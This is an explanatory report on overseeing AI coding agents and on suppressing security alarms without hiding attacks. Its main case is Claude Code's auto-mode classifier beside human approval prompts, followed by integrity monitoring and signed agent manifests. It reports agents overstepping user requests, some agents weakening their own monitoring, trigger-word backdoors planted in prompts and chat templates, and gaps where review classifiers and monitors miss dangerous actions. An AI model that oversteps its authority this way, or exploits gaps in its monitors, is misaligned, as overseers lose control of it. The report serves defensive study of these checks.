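Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the study. Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, can edit files and run shell commands (typed instructions to a computer). In manual mode it asks the user before running most commands, while in auto mode an AI model reviews them.

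A research company recruited the testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Auto mode also reviewed the same commands. Anthropic's totals imply this breakdown:

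| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed approval from both the tester and auto mode, 943 of them, or 89.6%, would have been stopped. Adding the person would have helped very little. Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

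Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length. Each tester received only one dangerous command, so the testers' early and late rates come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether the command's timing was random. If it wasn't, testers who clicked quickly may have reached 50 prompts more often and read them less carefully.

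The decline could reflect habituation, but it also fits an explanation that did well in laboratory experiments on alarms, which is that people respond less when they think a real problem is unlikely. Someone who has approved 50 harmless commands has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. Either way, people give the least protection in long sessions.

### Approved commands, rejected plans and allow-rules

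Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of an agent's commands if 97% of them were safe and useful.

Anthropic compares this with how users respond when Claude presents a plan before starting work, which they reject 39% of the time. This shows that users don't approve every dialogue automatically, but they may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers described revising plans with their agents to steer the agents away from problems. The gap between 3% and 39% therefore partly reflects the different purposes of the two dialogues.

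Other studies give more direct evidence that people approve commands without reading them. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely these practitioners checked an agent depended partly on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. The researchers warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

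Many users have chosen to receive fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written at least one allow-rule by hand to let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules permit any shell command. Far more permit any command that starts with the name of a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic also found that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off altogether.

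Allow-rules resemble the exclusions that security teams add to noisy detection rules. People create both to stop interruptions they consider needless, and both can cover much more than the event that prompted them. An intruder can hide inside an excluded folder, and an agent under an attacker's control can use a permitted Python command. Allow-rules and exclusions normally have no end date. Dhananjeyan and U measured how long exclusions last, but no study has done the same for allow-rules.

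An allow-rule can do more immediate damage than an exclusion, though, because it removes a decision that would have come before the action, when someone could still prevent it. An exclusion hides an event from one detection rule, and another rule may still report it. However, users write allow-rules for their own computers and can remove them when a project ends, while many security teams inherit exclusions from strangers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) concludes that always-allow choices reduce fatigue but "silently widen the trusted surface".

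*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and prompts that gave the user too little information contributed to 31. The reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often an allow-rule leads to damage.

### How auto mode reviews an action

Auto mode reviews only some of an agent's actions. Actions that only read files and commands that match a user's narrow allow-rules go ahead without review. So do file edits inside the project folder, because users can normally restore earlier versions with version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow or block each one. Auto mode suspends any allow-rule that would permit almost any program to run, because otherwise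 the classifier would never receive the most dangerous commands. The rule applies again when the user leaves auto mode.

As Anthropic first described it, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might make a bad action sound reasonable, or the output of tools, which might contain an attacker's instructions. In the first stage it gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second stage reasons through the same information before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages:

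| Actions tested | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from staff members' ordinary work | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false blocks but let through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% figure is uncertain because it is based on only 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

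In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission for a command that overwrites the project's history. Integrity alarms raise much the same problem. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken their own monitoring.

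When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running without a user present, it stops instead.

A false block usually just means the agent has to try again, so the classifier can be useful even if most of its blocks are false. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. With a miss rate of 17% and a false-block rate of 0.4%, only about 17% of blocks would be correct. A person who received all these blocks as alarms might soon start to ignore them. But at this rate, false blocks alone would bring the total to 20 only after about 5,000 harmless actions in one session.

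The classifier can also catch mistakes during routine administration. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. An AI model then graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant harm such as deleting rows from a company's live database.

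Harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Manual sessions also had higher rates of such harm at every other severity level tested.

These users had real projects at stake, so the comparison usefully adds to the experiment. But they chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different kinds of work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, the rate of serious unintended harm per 100,000 sessions would be higher in auto mode (7.2) than in manual mode (6.3). Anthropic's article gives neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions, so the comparison is only moderate evidence that auto mode prevents harm.

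### Dangers that the command text does not reveal

The commands in the tester study were clearly dangerous, but *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. In one task, the user asks the agent to cancel an old job, and the system also lists similar jobs that belong to other people. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond the user's authority. Auto mode allowed 81% of those 142.

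Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions were file edits inside the project folder, which never reached the classifier. When the usual command for a job was missing, the agent often edited the file that listed the jobs. Of the 160 actions it did review, the classifier still missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues stress that their test was designed to be hard, so these rates don't contradict Anthropic's 17%. They also published the results in April 2026, before Anthropic strengthened the classifier.

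A command can also have effects that its text does not reveal. "make clean" runs whatever cleaning instructions a project contains, which may delete temporary files in one project and source code in another. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. They also made a harmless version of each task, with the same request and command but safe code inside the tool. They then ran auto mode with a different company's model as the classifier, so results with Anthropic's own classifier might differ. The agent caused the hidden damage in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks.

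Wu and colleagues replaced the classifier with Caper, a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project. Caper gives the reviewing model a short report of what changed, and undoes the changes if the model blocks the command. Inside Claude Code, with the same agent and reviewing model, Caper reduced the share of dangerous tasks that ended in damage to 6.9%. It blocked 2.0% of the harmless twins, compared with 3.9% for auto mode. Showing the model a command's effects therefore helped much more than judging the command's text more strictly could have.

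Genuine and malicious updates can be like these twins, because the same command may install either. Running an update in isolation would expose one that deletes a file immediately. It would probably not have exposed the malicious 3CX phone app, which waited seven days before contacting the attackers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could delay the harm or detect the isolated environment, but they did not test such attacks.

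In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about Anthropic's announcement, software developer Willison (2026) accepts that automated review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he doubts that auto mode could stop an agent from following a project's instructions to run a third-party package that secretly steals data, and he wants more independent tests.

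In one test that Anthropic commissioned, an outside company called Trajectory Labs hid attacks in material that an agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on the same models without auto mode succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test shows little about what auto mode's classifier added.

### What the 13.6% figure can support

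Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it had a commercial reason to want the study to favour auto mode. It says business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. This doesn't mean the results are wrong, and an outside company recorded the testers' decisions. But the results depend heavily on the choice of test commands. A reviewer that works from text is well suited to catching a clearly dangerous command, and Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the classifier's 89% depends on how it handled those few.

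The testers also had little to lose, because they were not working on their own projects and would not have lost any files to a dangerous command in a test environment. Their possible loss, L in the rule for when an alarm is worth checking, was close to zero, so even a few seconds of reading may have seemed wasteful. Developers working on their own code might catch more dangerous commands. Professional testers are also used to artificial environments, and some may have recognised a dangerous command but assumed it would do no harm there.

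People did much better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without professional software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action separately, another had an automated reviewer, and the third wrote standing rules to allow, forbid or ask about each of four kinds of action.

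Yan's results imply that people who approved each action blocked roughly 60% of the unrequested ones. The automated reviewer blocked about 54%, and people with standing rules blocked about 40%. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts and had judged examples of each kind of action beforehand, so they had more reason to be alert than Anthropic's testers. Unrequested actions were also far more common in Yan's study, at 39% of the total.

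The standing rules did not help as intended because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. This sent most decisions back to the approval prompts, which people often approved. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. Writing rules in advance therefore does not guarantee more careful decisions.

Some evidence also comes from real projects. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenths of the reviews. Approval of changes written by people did not rise in the same projects, so the reviewers had not simply become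 more lenient about everything.

Yu and colleagues consider habituation under a growing workload the most likely explanation. But they had no measure of the code's quality, and the agents received updates during the seven months. If the agents had improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more of their changes and comment less.

Approval prompts also differ from integrity alarms in ways that could make people either more or less careful. A prompt stops the agent until someone answers, so refusing it delays the user's own work. An integrity alarm usually reports a change that has already happened, and the recipient can ignore it. The testers could also recognise the danger from the command itself, while someone alerted to a changed key has to look elsewhere to find out whether the change was authorised. The 13.6% figure shows that people can miss obvious danger among routine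 requests, but because of these differences it is not an estimate of how many integrity alarms they would miss.

### Does agent design wear down oversight?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people oversee AI agents badly partly because of how companies design the agents. Users have to pursue their own goals while checking permissions, following a long series of actions and foreseeing the consequences. Agents produce information faster than anyone can read it. Their frequent prompts encourage quick, habitual decisions, but good oversight requires slow, deliberate ones.

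Mitchell and colleagues also argue that people who leave a task to an agent get less practice at it and, over time, become worse at recognising its mistakes. They summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer". Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine does by itself, the less prepared its operators are for the rare occasion when they have to step in.

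Training could make this worse. Developers may use approvals as evidence that an agent did well, but a tired user may approve a plan only because it sounds confident. An agent trained on such approvals could learn to write plans that are easy to skim, and users might then check them even less carefully. This feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility and do not show that it has happened.

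If people catch only 13.6% of dangerous commands and a classifier catches 89%, as Anthropic's results indicate, it is safer to let the classifier review them. The classifier doesn't tire, and users who are no longer interrupted have less reason to turn off every check. Mitchell and colleagues could accept this for routine commands. Their proposals include automatic checks and limits on what an agent may do without approval, so that people can save their attention for decisions that need judgement.

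The harder disagreement is over how well people review actions once a classifier handles most of them. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and Claude Code returns control to the user when the classifier keeps blocking its actions. In both cases, someone who rarely reviews commands has to review an important one, possibly without having followed the work. They may review it badly for lack of practice, or well because the unusual interruption gets their attention. Anthropic's experiment can't settle this, because its testers answered ordinary prompts throughout and never took over from a classifier.

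Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways to keep people capable of oversight. An agent could present a completed group of related actions for review instead of asking about each one. Reviewers could record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation. Employers could rotate reviewers, require breaks and have staff regularly do the underlying work without AI. They could also plant errors to test whether reviewers notice them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse.

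Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They respond that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while the work is under way. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree these would help, but note that explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and that no interface can eliminate the fatigue of a long shift. The third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that developers who train AI on human ratings still depend on people to judge it well.

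The case for redesigning agents is stronger than the case that oversight permanently damages people's abilities. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that users engage more when a dialogue gives them a meaningful decision, but it doesn't measure how much danger they catch. The evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite for lasting skill loss comes mostly from self-reports and from other uses of AI and automation, such as essay writing. They cite no study that measured how many dangerous actions the same people caught before and after months of supervising agents.

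### AI triage of security alarms

Security teams can similarly use AI to sort, or triage, their alarms. Ndichu and colleagues divide this work into four stages: removing likely false alarms, ranking the rest, grouping alarms from the same attack, and helping analysts investigate and write reports. Few of the 87 core studies in their survey tested a system in a working security operations center. Most of the others used public datasets, simulations or artificial data.

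Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov built a system that carries out the early part of investigating a security alarm (*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, 2026). Given the alarm and a summary of recent network activity, a language model chooses up to four prepared database searches, may write one of its own, and picks keywords to look for in other logs. A second call to the model summarises the evidence. A third classifies the alarm as malicious, benign or uncertain, or sends the case back for one more round of searches.

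The system reached correct verdicts significantly more often than the same models did without these steps. But Eilertsen and colleagues tested it only on logs from one half-hour attack and from a quiet period on the same server, after an invented alarm whose only text was "Suspicious behaviour". They did not test it on authorised maintenance that resembled an attack, such as a scheduled security scan.

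Unlike an exclusion, which silences every alarm that matches a pattern, AI triage can examine each alarm, but it can still hide attacks. Suppose a security operations center receives 24,000 alarms a day and 1 in 10,000 is real. If a triage system closes 99% of the false alarms and wrongly closes 10% of the real ones, analysts will have about 242 alarms left to check each day, about two of them real. The system will also close a real alarm about once every four days.

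### When the reviewer is updated

Automated reviewers also need maintenance, and an update can make one better overall but worse at particular tasks. Apollo Research, an AI safety testing company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which updated the classifier by giving it more information about the projects it was protecting. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had not shared. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

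Suppose the old version missed 120 attacks out of 1,000. The new one would catch about 60 of these but miss about 18 of the 880 that the old one caught. An operator who looked only at the overall miss rate would see the improvement but not the 18 new misses. Anthropic doesn't report whether the new version blocked more harmless actions. To find new misses and new false alarms, an operator would have to run both versions on the same dangerous and harmless examples and compare their decisions one by one.

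Changing the model behind a reviewer can affect both how much damage gets through and how many harmless actions are blocked. Wu and colleagues gave two models the same conversations and commands. Without a report of the commands' effects, switching from the weaker model to the stronger one reduced the share of dangerous tasks that ended in damage from 25.5% to 17.6%, but raised the share of matching harmless tasks that were blocked from 53.9% to 61.8%. With the report, the switch reduced damage from 33.3% to 7.8% and false blocks from 4.9% to 1.0%. An organisation therefore can't tell from a change in the number of blocks whether its reviewer has improved.

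An update can replace a human reviewer with an automated one. In August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on three kinds of plan. By 12 November, it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Users could still choose manual approval, and administrators could set the mode for a whole organisation.

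## How can planned changes be kept quiet without hiding attacks?

The safest way to silence alarms for planned changes is usually to have the system that makes each change record it in advance. The monitor then raises an alarm only for changes that match no record. To get past it, an attacker has to write a false record or get a harmful change approved, whereas they can exploit a maintenance window by choosing the right time and many exclusions by choosing the right file name. Organisations can also put time limits on silenced alarms. Some alarms will remain under any of these methods, so organisations can rank them and plant false threats to test whether staff still respond.

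### Silencing by time, by pattern and by record

A maintenance window is a set period, such as 2 a.m. to 4 a.m. every Sunday, when a monitor raises no alarms. It is easy to set up, and nobody has to predict which files an update will alter. But it also suppresses alarms about everything else that happens during those hours. Two hours a week is only 1.2% of the year, so an attack at a random time would rarely fall within the window, but an attacker who knew the schedule could use it every time.

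Pausing an integrity monitor's alarms during a maintenance window only postpones them, because the patched files still differ from the baseline when the window closes. The alarms will then go off unless someone updates the baseline. If that person accepts every file that changed during the window, they also accept any file an intruder changed, so a two-hour window can hide an attack for years.

An exclusion silences every event that matches its pattern, at any time of day. Dhananjeyan and U found that an ordinary user could match about 64% of the file names and paths in the exclusions of Sigma, a public collection of detection rules. Other exclusions depend on the text of a command, which attackers write themselves.

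A change record is more specific. The system that makes a change records what it is changing and who authorized it. The monitor needs a way to authenticate the record, such as a digital signature or a database that only one system can write to. When the monitor detects a change, it calculates an identifier, such as the new file's hash, and looks for the same identifier among the records. A match silences the alarm for that file only. If an intruder replaces another file in the same folder in the same minute, the monitor still raises an alarm.

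| Method | What the monitor ignores | What an attacker must do to benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance window | Any change during a set period | Act during that period |
| Exclusion | Any event that matches a pattern | Match the pattern, at any time |
| Authenticated change record | A change whose identifier matches a record | Write a false record, or get a harmful change approved |

The record has to be precise. An entry such as "patching the web servers on Sunday" contains no identifier to match, so a monitor that relied on it would in effect be applying a maintenance window. An organisation can also combine the methods, for example by making a record valid for two hours on one group of machines.

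### How Cloudflare recognises its own certificates

Cloudflare's Certificate Transparency service used to email website owners about every new certificate for their domains, including those Cloudflare had obtained for them. *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*, by Yang and Nakarikanti, explains that the company changed this in 2026. Some of Cloudflare's certificates renewed every 60 days. One customer wrote on the company's forum that they had switched off the alerts for all their sites because so many were about normal renewals. "I wasn't even actually reading them by the end," they added.

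False alarms were also likely to become more frequent. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules for certificates, has voted to cut the maximum certificate lifetime to 47 days by 2029. An owner who moved from 90-day certificates to 47-day ones would receive about twice as many alerts, even if the risk of an attack stayed the same.

Cloudflare's ordering system had the information needed to recognise the company's own certificates, but its alerting system read the public logs and had no access to the orders.

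Connecting the two systems was difficult because each order produces two log entries. The certificate authority first logs a draft called a pre-certificate and receives signed timestamps as evidence of logging. It then adds these timestamps to the final certificate and logs that too. The alerting system already calculated a fingerprint, a hash of the contents that the two versions share, to avoid sending two emails.

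Storing this fingerprint in the ordering system as well would not have reliably prevented false alarms. The ordering system never receives the pre-certificate, so it could calculate the fingerprint only once the final certificate arrived. By then, the alerting system might already have read the pre-certificate in a log, found no matching order and emailed the customer.

Cloudflare's engineers concluded that the identifier needed four properties:

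- **Early:** the ordering system can record it before anything reaches a log.
- **Consistent:** it stays the same from the order to the final certificate.
- **Reproducible:** the alerting system can calculate it from the log entry alone.
- **Unique:** it belongs to only one order.

The certificate's public key has all four. Cloudflare generates a new key pair for each certificate before placing the order, and the public key then appears in the order, the pre-certificate and the final certificate. The ordering system now stores a SHA-256 hash of the public key as soon as it generates the pair. When a new certificate appears in a log, the alerting system hashes its public key and looks for a match among the stored hashes. If it finds one, it sends no email. Otherwise, it alerts the owner as before.

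An attacker who deceived a certificate authority into issuing a certificate for a customer's domain would trigger an alert unless the certificate contained one of Cloudflare's recorded public keys. Copying a public key is easy, but a valid certificate request also requires the matching private key, which only Cloudflare has. Even if a careless authority failed to check for the private key, the attacker could not use the certificate to impersonate the site without it. Suppressing alerts for certificates from the customer's usual authority would have been much easier to exploit, because the attacker could have deceived that authority.

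The design also tends to fail safely. If the ordering system does not record a key, the customer gets an unnecessary email, whereas a mistake in an exclusion can hide an attack.

Customers still get a needless email each time they renew a certificate that they obtained elsewhere and uploaded, because Cloudflare did not generate its key. They also have to trust Cloudflare more than before. If someone inside the company ordered a certificate improperly, its key would match a record and the customer would get no email, although Cloudflare would still have a record of the order.

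More than 650,000 domains use the service, but Yang and Nakarikanti don't report how many alerts the redesign removed or whether customers now read the rest. The redesign is a good example of how to match changes to records, but it isn't yet evidence that people respond better afterwards.

### A signed list for an AI agent

An operator can use the same method for an AI agent by listing what the agent should consist of after each update:

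1. Before the update, the release system lists the expected model version, a hash of the system prompt, a hash of each tool definition and the fingerprints of the agent's keys.
2. It signs the list with a private key that neither the agent nor the people who edit its prompt can use.
3. At deployment, the monitor verifies the signature, calculates the same values from the installed agent and compares them with the list.
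4. If every value matches, the monitor writes a log entry. If any value differs, it raises an alarm.

The monitor can repeat the comparison every hour to catch later changes. An organisation that gave 500 agents a new prompt would then receive no alarms if the update went to plan. If an intruder changed one agent's prompt differently on the same day, only that change would set off an alarm.

Cloudflare's four properties matter here too. The release system has to sign the list before the update, or the monitor will raise alarms while it waits for the list. The values have to stay consistent. If the agent's software inserts today's date into the prompt, the hash will change every day, so the list should contain a hash of the prompt without the date. The monitor has to be able to reproduce each value, which is difficult with a rented model because the operator can list only its version name.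 If the developer changed the model under the same name, the change would go unnoticed.

Cloudflare generates a new key for every certificate, but an old prompt always has the same hash. An attacker could restore last year's prompt, which had a known weakness, along with last year's correctly signed list, so the monitor has to reject out-of-date lists. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes including a timestamp in a signed record of each request to a tool. *AgentHub* (2025), a design for a public registry of agents, gives each version a status such as "active", "retired" or "revoked", and records when and why the status changed.

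Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of comparison, though without signatures, in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*. They hashed six parts of an agent, including its model, system prompt and tools, then tampered with one part at a time in ways meant to leave its answers to test questions acceptable. The hashes necessarily exposed all six kinds of tampering, because each changed a hashed part. Checking the agent's answers worked much worse. Simple rules accepted 88.6% of the answers from tampered agents, and GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model, accepted 94.1%.

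In one test, Su and colleagues added a malicious instruction to an agent's prompt that took effect only when a certain word appeared. The agent made the same decisions as the original on ordinary test questions, but 81% of its answers to 58 requests containing the word were harmful. Comparing hashes exposed the change before anyone used the word.

The comparison missed a similar attack through the chat template, which formats a conversation before the model reads it. The template was not on the list, so every hash matched, yet 86% of the answers to requests with the trigger word were harmful. A useful list must therefore include everything that can affect the agent's behaviour. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) proposes a fuller list for each tool, covering its description, program, configuration, optional features and the outside services it uses. This list identifies passwords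 and keys by version, so it doesn't expose the secrets. Operators can also find missing items by tracing which settings a tool reads.

Su and colleagues also made two harmless changes, rewording the prompt and installing a minor update to a supporting program. The agent's decisions stayed the same, but the hashes no longer matched. These mismatches would be false alarms unless someone had already signed a new list. If staff produced the list afterwards by copying whatever was running, they could sign an intruder's change by mistake, just as an administrator can accept a malicious file into a baseline.

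Similar methods can help with ordinary computers. Ruffin and colleagues found that the attestation tool Keylime raised false alarms after operating system updates. According to *PRA-TLS*, dynamically generated policies reduce these false alarms.

In the earlier example of 500 agents, recognising 99.9% of authorised changes would make about 1 alarm in 37 real. Many of the remaining false alarms would probably come from people who bypassed the release system, perhaps to make an urgent repair at night. A quick way to record emergency changes would reduce these alarms. Requiring a second person's approval would prevent an intruder with one stolen account from recording a change alone.

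### Harmful changes with valid records

A signature can show who authorised a change, but the change may still be dangerous. The malicious 3CX update carried the company's genuine signature, so a monitor that relied on the signature would have raised no alarm.

In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured a similar weakness in groups of AI agents. One agent read a user's request and passed the work to others. In the version with signatures, that agent first listed the user's requirements, then ordinary software signed the list and later checked the group's final decision against it. With one model, this reduced unsafe decisions under attack from 69.4% to 9.0%. Attackers who altered a signed list on its way to another agent never caused an unsafe decision.

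The researchers then inserted one malicious line before the software signed the list. Unsafe decisions rose from 14.6% to 37.5% with that model, and from 16.7% to 97.2% with another. In all of these unsafe cases, the software had signed a list that was already corrupt.

Adding checks before the signature blocked all the unsafe decisions in this test but also refused 11% to 46% of legitimate requests, depending on the model. The researchers had based the checks on the wording of their own attacks, so other attacks might get through. An organisation that checks updates strictly before signing them may likewise have fewer alarms after deployment but more false alarms before it.

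Anyone who controls the record of authorised changes can also prevent an alarm. An intruder who takes over the release system can add their own changes to the record, and an AI agent that can sign its own list of authorised changes can approve changes to its own prompt. One defence is to divide control among several systems. In an example from *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), an agent can release new software only after three separate systems have each signed a statement, one about the software's tests, one about the code review and one about a security scan. Each statement applies to a single request and soon expires. An attacker who controlled the testing system would still need the other two statements, but one who controlled the central service that checks the statements could approve anything.

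The monitor should also log every change for which it silences an alarm. If it stores the log where an intruder can't alter it, staff can regularly pick a few entries and ask the people named as approvers whether they approved those changes. This takes much less work than checking every change, and it may expose a false approval record that set off no alarm.

### Suppressions that expire

Chemical plants and refineries also have nuisance alarms, such as those from a broken sensor awaiting repair. Operators can temporarily hide such an alarm by "shelving" it. instrumentation.co.za's *Yokogawa’s alarm shelving capability* (2018), an article about one supplier's product, explains how industry standards distinguish shelving from two other kinds of suppression. Engineers can design an alarm to stay silent in certain conditions, such as when part of the plant is shut down. Staff can also take an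 alarm out of service, usually by hand and often for maintenance. The control system automatically brings back a shelved alarm, but an alarm that someone has simply disabled may never return if everyone forgets about it.

EEMUA, an industry association, discussed shelving in its 1999 guideline on alarms, and later editions recommend having fewer than 30 alarms shelved. The current international standard, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), has sections on recording shelved alarms, reviewing alarms when shifts change and monitoring for unauthorised suppression.

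Suppliers and standards bodies have also tried to prevent temporary suppressions from becoming permanent. The OPC Foundation, which publishes a communication standard for industrial equipment, requires a system to treat an alarm as unshelved if the system can't determine the alarm's state after a restart. Rubicon Water's *Shelving and Unshelving Alarms in the Alarm List* describes software that lets operators extend a shelving period, but only up to a maximum counted from when they first shelved the alarm.

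Security teams could give each exclusion an end date in the same way. About 87% of Sigma's exclusions were still in force after three years. Since August 2024, Sigma users have been able to write an exclusion as a separate object that applies to many rules at once. These objects would be a convenient place to record an owner and an end date, though a mistake in one could silence many rules.

Dhananjeyan and U counted 1,381 exclusions still in force. If each expired after a year, maintainers would have to review about 27 a week. Many would be worth renewing because the harmless software they cover still runs, and busy maintainers might start renewing all of them without checking. A team could reduce this work by letting exclusions that no longer match anything expire automatically.

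An end date limits how long an attacker can use an exclusion, but it doesn't stop an attack before that date. For integrity alarms, shelving has one advantage over a maintenance window in which staff accept every change. If nobody has updated the baseline, a changed file will still differ from it when the shelving ends, so the alarm will return.

### Ranking alarms by risk

Risk-based alerting helps analysts decide which of the remaining alarms to check first. The system usually gives each alarm a risk score, adds up the scores for each user or computer, and notifies an analyst only when the total is high enough. For example, a crashed program, a new user account and a large upload may each be harmless, but all three on one computer in a day could be signs of an intruder. Practitioners proposed the method in 2018, and some organisations have reported large improvements. One said the share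 of its alarms that were real rose from about 7% to 33%.

Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, carried out what they describe as its first systematic evaluation. They ranked alarms by risk instead of setting a threshold, so that analysts could start at the top and continue for as long as they had time. The ranking combined five factors:

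- how severe the rule's author considered the event
- how many alarms the same computer produced at about the same time
- how many different kinds of alarm it produced
- how rare that kind of alarm was
- how irregular its timing was

The researchers tested the ranking on eight sets of alarms from one company's network and four artificial test environments, all with simulated attacks. To keep the test fair, they set the five factors' weights for each set using only the other seven. The average AUC, the chance that a random real alarm ranked above a random false one, was 0.92. Ranking by severity alone scored 0.72, and a random order would score 0.5.

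In the set with the smallest share of real alarms, 44 of 9,186 alarms came from an attack. An analyst who checked the top 10% of the combined ranking would have found 43 of those 44, compared with about 29 with a ranking by severity.

The number of different kinds of alarm was the most useful single factor, with an average AUC of 0.87. This could help during updates, because Uetz and colleagues expect a change in harmless activity to set off many alarms of only one or two kinds, while an attack with several steps is likely to set off more kinds. But their ranking also gives a higher score to computers with many alarms close together, so a patch that altered hundreds of files could move a computer to the top. They did not test large authorised updates separately.

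Ranking is less promising for a single unauthorised change. An attacker who edits one agent's prompt may set off only one alarm, which could receive a low score. If the organisation with 500 agents silenced no alarms, it would have 36,001 a year. Analysts who checked only the top 10% would still read 3,600 alarms to find at most one real one. Ranking therefore works better after change records have removed most of the false alarms.

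An attacker who understands the ranking could wait longer between steps or start a noisy attack elsewhere as a distraction. The first tactic is difficult because one step often sets off several rules at once. The best version of the ranking can also need half an hour to finish scoring, because it takes later alarms into account. With only earlier alarms, the average AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.75.

Unlike an exclusion, ranking leaves every alarm available to check. But Uetz and colleagues did not test ranking with analysts, so its effect on alarm fatigue is unknown. Analysts who don't trust the ranking might still check every alarm.

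Limiting how often a rule can fire is a simpler way to reduce bursts of alarms. Teuwen and colleagues found that rules without such a limit caused significantly more needless work at a commercial security operations centre. During an update, however, a limit of one alarm an hour could hide an intruder's change if an authorised change had already triggered that hour's alarm. Grouping alarms by the hash of the new file would be safer. If 500 agents received the same prompt, their alarms would form one group, and an agent with a different prompt would stand out.

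### Planted test alarms

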